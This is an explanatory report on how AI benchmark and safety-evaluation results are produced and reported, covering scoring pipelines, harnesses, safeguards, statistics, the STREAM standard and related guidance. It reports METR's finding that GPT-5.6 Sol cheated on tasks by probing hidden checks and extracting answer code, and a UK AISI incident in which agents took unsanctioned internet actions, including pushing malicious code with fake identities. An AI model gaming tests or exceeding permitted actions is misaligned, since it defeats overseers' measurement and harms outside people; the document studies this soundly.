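Crashes and unreadable answers are easier to fix, but they can outweigh everything else that affects a score. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity tests using ten models. The software for one test limited answers to five tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, but the cloud service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The marking software then searched the error messages for answer letters, found a few by accident and gave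 the model 0.3 per cent. When the researchers raised the limit to 16, the model scored 81.4 per cent.

On another test, the official software left unreadable answers out of the count. It could read only two of the 1,000 answers from Gemma-4, an open-weight model from Google, and both were right, so the score was 100 per cent. Counting the other 998 as failures gives 0.2 per cent. Gemma-4 scored 70.9 per cent after the researchers standardised the prompts and the marking.

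Berriche and colleagues found these faults in cybersecurity tests and did not check for them in other fields. However, any developer could easily follow their advice to state what share of answers are invalid and whether those answers count in the total.

Grader errors can distort measures other than accuracy. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example from a customer service test. If an AI agent is confident and right but the answer key is wrong, the agent looks overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own success than it had on the full test.

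### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating is harder to classify, because a model that cheats still produces the required result. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR uses these tasks to estimate a model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this length is the time a human would need, not the time the model runs.

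METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the checks METR would run on its work. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness.

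| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

At 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest estimate is nearly seven working weeks. The longest tasks in the set take a person about a day, so the two higher estimates describe tasks much longer than any Sol attempted.

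Suppose a model makes ten attempts at day-long tasks, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cases of cheating. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the testers leave it out and 70 per cent if it counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50 per cent, so depending on the rule, it could be shorter than a day, exactly a day or longer. If the rate stays above 50 per cent even on the longest tasks, testers have to extrapolate to estimate the horizon.

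None of the three rules is right for every purpose. METR's standard rule measures what a model achieves by permitted means, but it may understate ability, because a model that cheated might also have solved the task honestly. Counting cheating as success may overstate ability, because hidden files containing the answer are seldom available in ordinary work. Excluding attempts that involved cheating would be reasonable if cheating were equally common on all tasks, but in METR's data this removed every attempt at several informative long tasks. That helps explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five working years.

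METR said it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based that conclusion on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A model report that cited METR's conclusion next to the 11.3-hour figure would therefore wrongly suggest that the figure supported the conclusion.

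The cheating was also evidence about the model's tendencies. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But if later models misbehave much less, METR may worry more, since those models may have learned to avoid detection. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect the cheating rate, so testers need to report the wording as well.

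### How the harness, format and scoring method matter

Test conditions can change a score as much as counting rules can. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, all of which humans can solve. ARC Prize runs the test, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for Astra with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its models.

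| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's headline scores are its best on each harness, 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter. The two scores differ in reasoning effort as well as in harness. Even with reasoning set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter than its best result on the Standard harness.

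OpenAI put the 99.9 per cent figure in its launch announcement. News reports then compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent on the Standard harness. The technology news site TNW had made the same comparison and later explained the mistake in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the Standard harness, the two models scored 62.7 and 7.8 per cent, which is still a very large difference.

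ARC Prize now reports both results with labels because the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies' models, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A developer that wants to rule out a dangerous ability needs to test the model with the strongest setup a determined user could have. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000 and its 62.7 per cent run about $26,000, so users would have little reason to choose the weaker setup.

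The scoring method can reverse a ranking. Berriche and colleagues scored the same multiple-choice questions from RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity test, in two ways. When software extracted the answer from each model's written response, Gemma-4 scored 45.7 per cent and Qwen3.6 scored 85.9 per cent. When the researchers instead took the option to which each model assigned the highest probability, Gemma-4 scored 86.6 per cent and Qwen3.6 scored 59.2 per cent. They do not consider either method better in general. A developer that wants to show that a model lacks certain knowledge should at least explain the higher score, because the lower one may reflect trouble with the answer format.

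An easy answer format can hide progress. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined how OpenAI had tested o3 and an earlier model, o1, on faults in virology protocols. The models had to choose one correct answer from a list. Both scored 59 per cent, so a reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran a harder form in which a model must identify every correct answer. On this form o1 scored 35 per cent and o3 scored 44 per cent. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI had not ignored its advice.

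Human comparison scores also depend on test conditions. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model beat them on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. But on the virology test, the experts took a harder form than the model did, so that comparison makes the model look better than it should.

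A model's name doesn't always identify which version was tested. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), ChatGPT users got a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August, while users of OpenAI's coding tool stayed on the July version. A score for "GPT-5.6 Sol" could be for either version.

### Results with safeguards on and off

OpenAI gave METR two versions of Sol, the final one and one that METR calls "railfree". Testers need both to support claims about what a model can do without safeguards and how well its safeguards work.

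Suppose testers send a model 100 requests for help with malware. It gives 70 useful answers without safeguards and two with them. The average, 36, doesn't describe the model in either condition. If the developer published only the result with safeguards, readers couldn't see how much it relies on them, which matters if someone bypasses them or steals the model. The result without safeguards, published alone, would exaggerate what most customers can get.

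Reporting results with and without safeguards separately also shows whether the model or its safeguards changed. If the previous model gave 40 useful answers without safeguards and four with them, the new product looks twice as safe to its users. But the underlying model is much more capable of harm, so a failure of the safeguards would now be more serious.

"Safeguards off" can mean several things. A developer may switch off classifiers, the separate programs that screen requests, but leave the model's trained refusals in place. Some failures in such a test would still be refusals, so the report has to list which safeguards were active. Guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover safeguard tests, even automated tests of refusals, so a developer that follows it would need a separate method for them.

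### Counting actions of unequal severity

A count gives a trivial mistake the same weight as a serious attack. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed an incident in its own testing. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

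| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The overall rate was eight per cent of runs, but it was 21 per cent for Mythos 5, three per cent for Sol and zero for the rest. None of these rates measures how serious the actions were. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer rejected the code. Some other actions had limited effects in contained circumstances, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

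The count of 19 also depends on where one action ends and the next begins. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and AISI describes them as a few connected behaviours rather than separate incidents. The runs weren't fully independent either, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Applying the formula for independent trials to these results therefore would not give a reliable failure rate.

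Readers also cannot apply the rate to ordinary use, because AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. The prompt does not explain every case, because other agents broke the rules even though they had the instructions they needed. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

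Researchers at Princeton University recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of severity alongside the average. They contrast an agent that returns a result in the wrong format with one that deletes a company's working database. For each serious action, a developer could also record what prevented harm, since a report of "no harm" is less reassuring when it depended on one person's suspicion. AISI writes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that this depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

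### Chance and the choice of questions

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Chance has a large effect on a test this small. If a model scores *p* on *n* questions, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 70 per cent on 33 questions, the margin is roughly 16 points, so the interval runs from about 54 to 86 per cent.

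Whether repeated runs help depends on what the developer wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the fixed questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is its performance on all the similar questions the test might have contained.

Two imaginary models that average 70 per cent on the 33 questions illustrate the difference. The consistent model always gets the same 23 right and the other ten wrong. The erratic model has a 70 per cent chance of answering each question correctly.

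| 95 per cent margin | Consistent model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy, one run | 0 points | 16 points |
| Benchmark accuracy, ten runs | 0 points | 5 points |
| Generalised accuracy, one run | 16 points | 16 points |
| Generalised accuracy, ten runs | 16 points | 5 points |

Asking the consistent model the same questions again doesn't show how it would do on others, so only new questions would narrow its margin for generalised accuracy. Real models fall somewhere in between. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, describes two sets of tasks on which the tested models averaged about 83 per cent. On word problems about tables, the models answered each question more consistently, but their accuracy varied more between questions. The reverse was true for questions about logical validity.

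A claim about a dangerous ability nearly always concerns generalised accuracy, since attackers won't restrict themselves to the test questions. The invented company could repeat its 200 questions any number of times and still be unsure whether the model is below the threshold on laboratory faults in general. NIST found that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The calculation of generalised accuracy also assumes that the questions resemble a random sample of the wider subject, which is doubtful if experts picked them by hand.

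The erratic model is more dangerous than its average suggests if an attacker can try again and recognise a correct answer. With three attempts per question, it would get about 97 per cent of the questions right at least once, while the consistent model would still get 70 per cent. The erratic model is also harder to use safely, because nobody can work around failures that occur on different tasks each time. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times on 14 models and found that the same agent frequently produced different outcomes under identical conditions. They call their findings preliminary because they used only a few benchmarks.

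A margin of error accounts for chance but not for the choice of counting rule or harness. METR's interval of 5 to 40 hours does not contain 270 hours because METR calculated it with cheating counted as failure. Berriche and colleagues found that nine of their ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one test when all the tests used standard settings. Each of these moves kept its direction in at least 97.7 per cent of 5,000 random resamples of the questions, so chance in the choice of questions could not explain them.

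### The minimum a reader needs

A developer can put the information needed to interpret a score in one table. These are possible entries for the invented company.

| What to state | The invented company's entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version on sale, with its release date |
| Safeguards | Classifiers off, trained refusals still on |
| Harness and tools | The company's own software, with no web search |
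| Limits | One attempt and ten minutes per question |
| Format and scoring | Written answers, which two biologists marked against a key |
| Outcomes | 124 right, 56 wrong, 10 refusals, 4 timeouts, 3 unreadable answers, 3 connection failures |
| Counting rule | Everything except a right answer counts as failure: 62% |
| Results under other rules | 68.9% without the 20 unusable results, 72% if all 20 were right |
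| Cheating and underperformance | How staff looked for each, and how many cases they found |
| Grader errors | How many marks a second expert rechecked and changed |
| Questions and runs | 200 questions, one run each |
| Margin of error | 55 to 69% for similar questions, under the stated counting rule |
| Comparison | Trained biologists averaged 65% on the same questions, with the same tools and time |
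| Severity | Not relevant to knowledge questions; for an agent, the worst action in each run and what stopped it |

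## Checklists and standard records for reporting an evaluation

The invented company's table shows how the company arrived at 62 per cent, but not what kind of attacker it is worried about, who wrote the answer key, or what score would have stopped the release. A company that designs its own table can leave out these details, deliberately or not. With a shared checklist, every developer has to answer the same questions, so readers can spot the gaps.

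Medical researchers report clinical trials under the CONSORT guidelines, and machine-learning conferences have authors complete a reproducibility checklist. McCaslin and colleagues cite both as precedents for STREAM (Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports), which they refined after comments from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society.

### What STREAM requires

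STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. For each criterion, a model report earns half a point for meeting the minimum requirements and one point for meeting the conditions for full credit. The first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks but doesn't fully cover trials that measure how much a model helps people, or red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses.

The information has to be in the model report itself, because readers who have to assemble the evidence from several papers can easily miss an important part. If a public test's designers have published human experts' scores, a developer gets credit for them only if its report repeats them.

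The table shows one criterion from each group.

| Group | Misreading it helps prevent | Minimum | Full credit adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Any low score on a biology test shows that a model is safe | Whether the score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability | The scores that would count either way, the reasons, and whether the developer chose them before the test |
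| Test construction and grading | The answer key must be right | Who wrote the key, and their qualifications | Whether anyone checked it, and how |
| Elicitation | A low score shows the model's limits, when the testers may not have tried hard enough | The prompting methods, tools and sampling methods | Limits on time or length, how staff designed the prompts, and any data used for retraining |
| Performance | The reported score is exact | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs |
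| Baselines | "Expert level" refers to the right experts | How many people took the test, and their qualifications | How the developer recruited them |
| Interpretation | The results left no room for another conclusion | Which results would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible outsider |

Under threat relevance, a developer also has to describe the attacker, the kind of weapon and the abilities that would help. McCaslin and colleagues provide sample text about a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. The developer in their example gives its model a multiple-choice test on which human novices average 60 per cent. The developer treats a score below 60 as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, because the test is probably much easier than laboratory work. A score of 60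 or more is only minor evidence of the skill and leads to further testing, but a reader who didn't know this might take 61 per cent as proof of danger.

The developer must also show one test question with a sample answer, and may redact hazardous parts. For full credit, it must say whether the question is typical of the test. Otherwise it could show its hardest question and make the whole test look more demanding than it is.

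Grading has the most criteria because marks on written answers depend on judgement. If people mark the answers, the report describes who they are, whether they knew a model had written the answers, and how often they agreed. Suppose the invented company's two biologists disagreed on 30 of the 200 answers. The model is six right answers short of the threshold, so the result would depend on how the company settled those disagreements.

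If another AI model grades the answers, the developer has to name it and disclose whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts or another automated grader. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders favoured answers from models in their own family.

For elicitation, the developer has to identify the version it tested and the safeguards that were active. If it tested only an earlier version, it must estimate how much the released version differs to get full credit. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing with and without safeguards, partly because the version without them doesn't always score higher. In one OpenAI report, the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests, possibly because retraining a model not to refuse can also make it less capable.

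The performance group includes results under other test conditions. In the sample text, an imaginary model averages 47.3 per cent under standard conditions and 63.7 per cent with extra software, higher limits and the best of five answers. A developer that ran no such comparison can still get full credit if it explains why.

Human baselines can mislead in either direction. Experts who are bored, rushed or badly paid will score below their ability, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. STREAM therefore requires developers to report how much time participants had and what resources they could use. For full credit, developers must also describe how they motivated participants. A developer without a human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing a model only with other models can have a ratchet effect, in which each new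 model looks only a little more capable than the last, so no single report seems alarming even as absolute ability reaches a worrying level.

The interpretation criteria also cover the time staff had to consider the results before release, any notable disagreements, and a forecast of how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months. Reporting the time matters because developers have sometimes allowed only days or hours, and readers can't tell from even a long list of test results whether anyone had time to think about what they meant.

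### Three model reports from spring 2025

In October 2025 Reed and colleagues compared three model reports against the STREAM standard: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published all three before STREAM existed, so the comparison describes their reporting habits at the time, not how well they followed the standard.

For most tests, two analysts separately judged each criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three authors then met to settle differences, by majority vote if they could not agree. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising them. Because time was short, only one analyst made the initial assessment of the Gemini report.

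| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Laboratory protocols, open-ended | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Laboratory biology (its highest count) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology, and a test of weapons-related knowledge (its highest count) | 5 of 19 |

Reed and colleagues also recorded the best result for each criterion across all the tests. By this measure, the reports met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, including eight fully, and no report met the other seven. The figure of 16 combines the best parts of different reports, so it doesn't measure the quality of any single one. But most of the criteria are practical, since some developer had already met each of the 16 at least in part.

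STREAM has 28 criteria, but this tally is out of 23. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the reason seems to be that some criteria are alternatives. Three criteria apply when people mark the answers, and three others when a model does. Three apply when the developer has human scores, and two others when it has none. If only one set applies in each case, a test has at most 23 criteria to meet. The numbers in the table mostly fit this explanation. For example, the two Gemini tests are multiple-choice and have no human scores, so they skip all six marking criteria and the three for human scores, which leaves 19.

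Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic could have improved their reports by copying one another. All three used a version of the same virology test, whose answer format affected the scores for o3 and o1. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. A developer can often fill such gaps by copying a few facts from the paper that introduced the test.

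The seven omissions were harder to explain. No report included an example question, fully described elicitation, or specified concrete results that would have overturned its conclusion. Anthropic described its private set of 33 questions as covering biological weapons and specific steps of "the weaponization pathway". Readers could not tell from this whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. One example question, with the pathogen's name removed, would have helped.

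Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have withheld examples for security reasons, and may have withheld elicitation details because these could help attackers or competitors. These reasons only partly explain the omissions. OpenAI had published a partly redacted question in an earlier study, and a developer can show sensitive details to an outside body that confirms them publicly.

Not stating what would overturn a conclusion is more serious for a safety claim. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not state which combination of results would have put the model in a higher risk category. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole and may need to revise their views. They still recommend publishing an indicative set of results in advance, which would be useful even if it were not binding.

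The study has limits. Its three authors also helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with some of their judgements. They chose reports among the most detailed of their time, so the results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it was. But they had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, so the same companies may do better now.

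The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) covers eight developers and some newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It doesn't use STREAM's scoring, so it can't show how many of the gaps had closed. It reports that Anthropic ran its final safety tests on the released version of Sonnet 4.5, which is the kind of detail STREAM requires. It also reports that Anthropic ran no tests for chemical risk. This omission would not count against Anthropic under Reed and colleagues' method, which grades only the tests that appear in a report.

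### EvalCards and Evaluation Cards

STREAM covers one area of risk in depth. Two projects with similar names try to make results for any general-purpose model easier to find and compare. EvalCards, from 2025, is a short form for reporting a single model's results. Evaluation Cards, from 2026, is software that gathers published results for thousands of models.

Dhar and colleagues based EvalCards on a review of 68 papers about problems in reporting. Each card lists the types of input and output tested, such as text or images, and the languages tested. For each ability, it gives the benchmark, the metric, the score and the prompting method. Safety tests and outside risk assessments have their own sections. Dhar and colleagues also want each report to link to a form for disputing its claims and name the team that has to respond.

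The form was filled in for three models using public documents. In its release post for Qwen3-4B-Base, Alibaba described training in 119 languages but did not state which ones it had tested, and the benchmarks it cited covered 63. For Gemini Flash 2.0, Google mentioned an internal safety review but gave no concrete findings.

The card for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has a single safety score of 80.6, which is an average over six datasets. The developer had not published the result for each dataset. If the datasets had equal weight and a maximum of 100, the model could have scored zero on one and averaged 96.7 on the other five. The form that Dhar and colleagues designed made this problem easy to see, but without the six results they could not determine how the model did on particular risks such as toxicity or bias.

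The form also creates some confusion. When Dhar and colleagues could not find out how a developer had prompted a model, they put the score in the column for "alternative prompting". Someone who reads only the card would think the method was known. Similarly, "N.A" in the safety section means that the information was not public, so readers cannot tell whether the developer ran any safety tests. Separate entries for "unknown", "not tested" and "not published" would solve both problems. Dhar and colleagues call the format preliminary and have not yet tested it with users.

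Forms like this take work to complete. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation Cards* that developers have not widely adopted documentation that requires filling in new forms by hand. Their software instead collects results from leaderboards, testing programs and community contributions. It then matches different names for the same model and adds descriptions of the tests.

The software stores each score with its place in a five-level hierarchy:

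| Level | Meaning | For a GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Related tests | The MATH family |
| Composite | A collection that presents several tests together, if there is one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test with its own questions and scoring | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the test | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

Without the full path, a reader who saw "0.994 on MATH" might compare it with a score on a different set of questions.

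The hierarchy also keeps an average separate from its parts. For example, an entry on Stanford's HELM leaderboards that covers ten tests would become ten results, each with its own metric, plus an eleventh at the composite level for the overall average. The translation result would keep its BLEU label, so nobody would mistake it for a percentage of right answers. A reader who doubted the average could look up the ten results, if the source had published them.

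For each result, the software shows who reported the score and flags missing test settings, sparse documentation, and differences between reports. Researchers can see which settings are missing. A summary view for policymakers describes the gaps in plain language, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The software doesn't issue grades or rank models by completeness.

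Reuel and colleagues applied it to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing from 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The limit on answer length was missing from 95.6 per cent, and temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, from 93.9 per cent. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had reported results for the same model and benchmark. The outsiders' records contained 16.6 per cent of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none.

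These figures cover only what the software managed to collect, so developers may have published more. A setting reported in a long PDF isn't counted unless someone enters it in the database. The documentation figure is especially doubtful for this reason. The median benchmark had 10.7 per cent of the required information, or three fields out of 28. But the software found a matching description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark is almost certainly one without a description, and the figure partly reflects how well the matching worked.

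For 98.2 per cent of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers could not compare it with another. Of 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, 94 contained scores that differed by more than the software's five per cent threshold. In a broader count of all pairs reported by several parties, the share was much lower, at 7.2 per cent. The threshold ignores sampling error, so on a test of 200 questions chance alone could often produce a difference of that size.

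For safety benchmarks, 0.8 per cent of results had been reported only by the developer, compared with 15.1 per cent for tests of AI agents. The low figure for safety offers limited reassurance because the database can include only published results. Claims about weapons often rest on private tests, such as Anthropic's 33 questions, which outsiders cannot run without the developer's help.

### Guidance from government institutes

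Government institutes have started writing guidance for people who run tests. Three documents from 2026 cover overlapping subjects but differ in status and purpose.

| Document | Status | Main users | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | First public draft, released 30 January; comments until 31 March | Technical staff at developers, outside testers and organisations that use AI | Choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results |
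| NAAIMES best practice | Published in July | Outside testers | Choosing existing tests, designing the procedure, drawing out a model's abilities, and finding errors |
| NIST AI 200-2 | First public draft, announced 7 August; comments until 6 October | Organisations that want to assess AI systems for their own purposes | A four-stage method for designing an assessment |

NIST AI 800-2 comes closest to a reporting standard. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends that testers report confidence intervals or standard errors and qualify their claims. The invented company could follow this advice by writing "62 per cent on these questions, with an interval from 55 to 69" and stating that the result applies to written answers without web search.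 NIST AI 800-3 covers the statistics in more depth and separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar ones.

*Best Practice* (2026) is by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of nine countries and the European Union. It builds on the NIST draft and covers automated tests, in which software or another AI model marks the answers. Testers should first state why they are running a test and define exactly what it measures. If an ability has several components, they should measure them separately or make sure one doesn't distort the measurement of another. For the invented company, that would mean a separate score for the 50 questions about the step where amateurs usually fail.

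NAAIMES warns that automation can distort a test, because testers may come to favour whatever software can mark easily. It recommends that testers inspect the questions by hand where possible and compare the automated marks with human judgements on a representative sample. When comparing models, they should always use the same marking rules, but they may vary the prompts if they want to find each model's best performance, since a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly.

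The document also advises testers to record every change they make to a procedure, with the reason and the effect on the results. This history can change how readers interpret the final score. Suppose the invented company tried four prompts and got scores of 50, 54, 58 and 62 per cent. The score was still rising when the staff stopped, and one more attempt might have taken it past 65. If the scores had been 61, 62, 61 and 62, further work on the prompts would look less promising. Readers can't tell these two cases apart if the report gives only the final 62 per cent.

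NAAIMES's scope excludes interpreting results, testing a model's tendencies, and studying how much a model helps people. A tester could therefore follow all its advice and still have no guidance on whether a score of 62 per cent supports a safety claim. STREAM's interpretation criteria are more useful for interpreting results, although they leave the judgement to the developer.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), takes a broader approach. It sets out principles meant for all evaluators, including those whose tests are not automated, and presents them as consistent with both NIST AI 800-2 and the NAAIMES document.

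NIST AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), introduces a method for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). An organisation starts from its own objectives and puts together a set of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on the concepts it wants to measure. The method covers AI systems from statistical models to agents and focuses on their effects in real use. A hospital could use it to plan an assessment of a medical chatbot. The method is less suited to comparing developers' claims, because two organisations with different objectives would design different assessments.

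### Models that users have modified

All these records describe a particular version of a model, so they may no longer apply once someone downloads the model and changes it. Suppose an open-weight model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests in its developer's tests. A software company retrains it on customer emails, and the new version refuses only 70. If the company copies the original model card, the figure of 95 will mislead its customers, even though the original developer reported the result honestly.

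*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found almost no link between a model's popularity and the depth of its documentation, so people who build on a widely used model cannot assume that its card is more detailed than an obscure model's.

For example, Dhar and colleagues found no specific safety evaluations of Qwen3-4B-Base in the documents they examined. Others commonly train base models like this one further, and a company that did so would have no published safety result to compare with its own.

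STREAM requires developers of open models to forecast how performance might improve over the next 12 to 24 months, as well as the next three to six. The longer forecast is needed because releases are often irreversible and other people will keep finding better tools and training methods, but it cannot cover every modification. Results from tests without safeguards are also more useful to later users than results with them, because retraining can weaken refusals while leaving the underlying knowledge intact.

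Whoever modifies a model therefore needs to add to its record. A useful entry would name the exact original version, describe the new training data and tools, and list which of the original tests the modifier reran. Results from tests that nobody reran should stay labeled as the original version's results. This would be a modest task for a company with paying customers but a lot to expect of a hobbyist. Open-weight developers could help by publishing their non-hazardous tests in a form that others can run.

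### Whether a complete checklist can hide a poor test

A developer can complete every item in any of these schemes and still run a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using their standard directly to judge whether a model is safe.

The objection applies even to a perfect reporting score. The invented company's test has written answers, human markers and a human baseline, so 23 criteria apply. Meeting all of them in full would give false comfort, because the company would still be comparing its model with trained biologists when its concern is novices, and its safety claim would still be unsupported.

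But to earn full credit, the company would have to describe the novice attacker, justify its threshold and give the qualifications of the people who set the baseline. Any attentive reader could then see that the comparison doesn't fit the threat. The objection is much stronger against using the total as a measure of safety than against requiring the information.

Like other composite scores, the total doesn't show which criteria a report missed. A report that fully meets 20 of 23 criteria scores 87 per cent whichever three are missing. Readers can still learn a good deal from a report that omits the forecast, the number of questions and the time staff had to consider the results. But they can't tell whether a model's low score shows inability if the report leaves out the safeguards that were active, the elicitation methods and the results that would overturn the conclusion. Regulators and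 customers should treat those last three items as essential to any claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, however well the developer has documented the rest.

McCaslin and colleagues tried to make empty answers harder to give by replacing vague questions, such as how the developer built the test, with specific ones, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. They then clarified the wording in response to a trial in which five people used a draft to score two model reports. This helps, but even a specific answer can reveal little about quality. For example, the sample text mentions 240 hours spent trying to get around a model's safeguards, but a reader can't tell from that number whether the attackers were skilled.

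Disclosure also can't reveal a fault the developer missed. OpenAI's expert screening of SWE-bench Verified would satisfy a STREAM-style criterion on quality control, but the experts missed the flawed checks that the later audit found.

A checklist also cannot detect a false entry. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions data for its diesel cars. A company willing to do that could fill in every field of a form. Someone outside the company would have to repeat the test or inspect the original records to catch the false entries.

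## What EU and US state law requires developers to document

Legislators have made some documentation compulsory, whereas STREAM and the guidance from government institutes are voluntary. The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The laws differ most in who can read the evidence. Under the European rules, a regulator receives a detailed file and the public may receive only a summary. The two states make developers publish summaries but require little of the evidence behind them.

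### The AI Act and its voluntary code

The AI Act is binding law, and its Article 53 sets documentation duties for providers of general-purpose models. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of the *Code of Practice* (2025), which turns these duties into specific measures. In a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the safety chapter describe it as one way to comply with part of the Act.

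Signing the Code is voluntary. Developers that don't sign may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act, but signing gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a detailed list to check the company against. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports.

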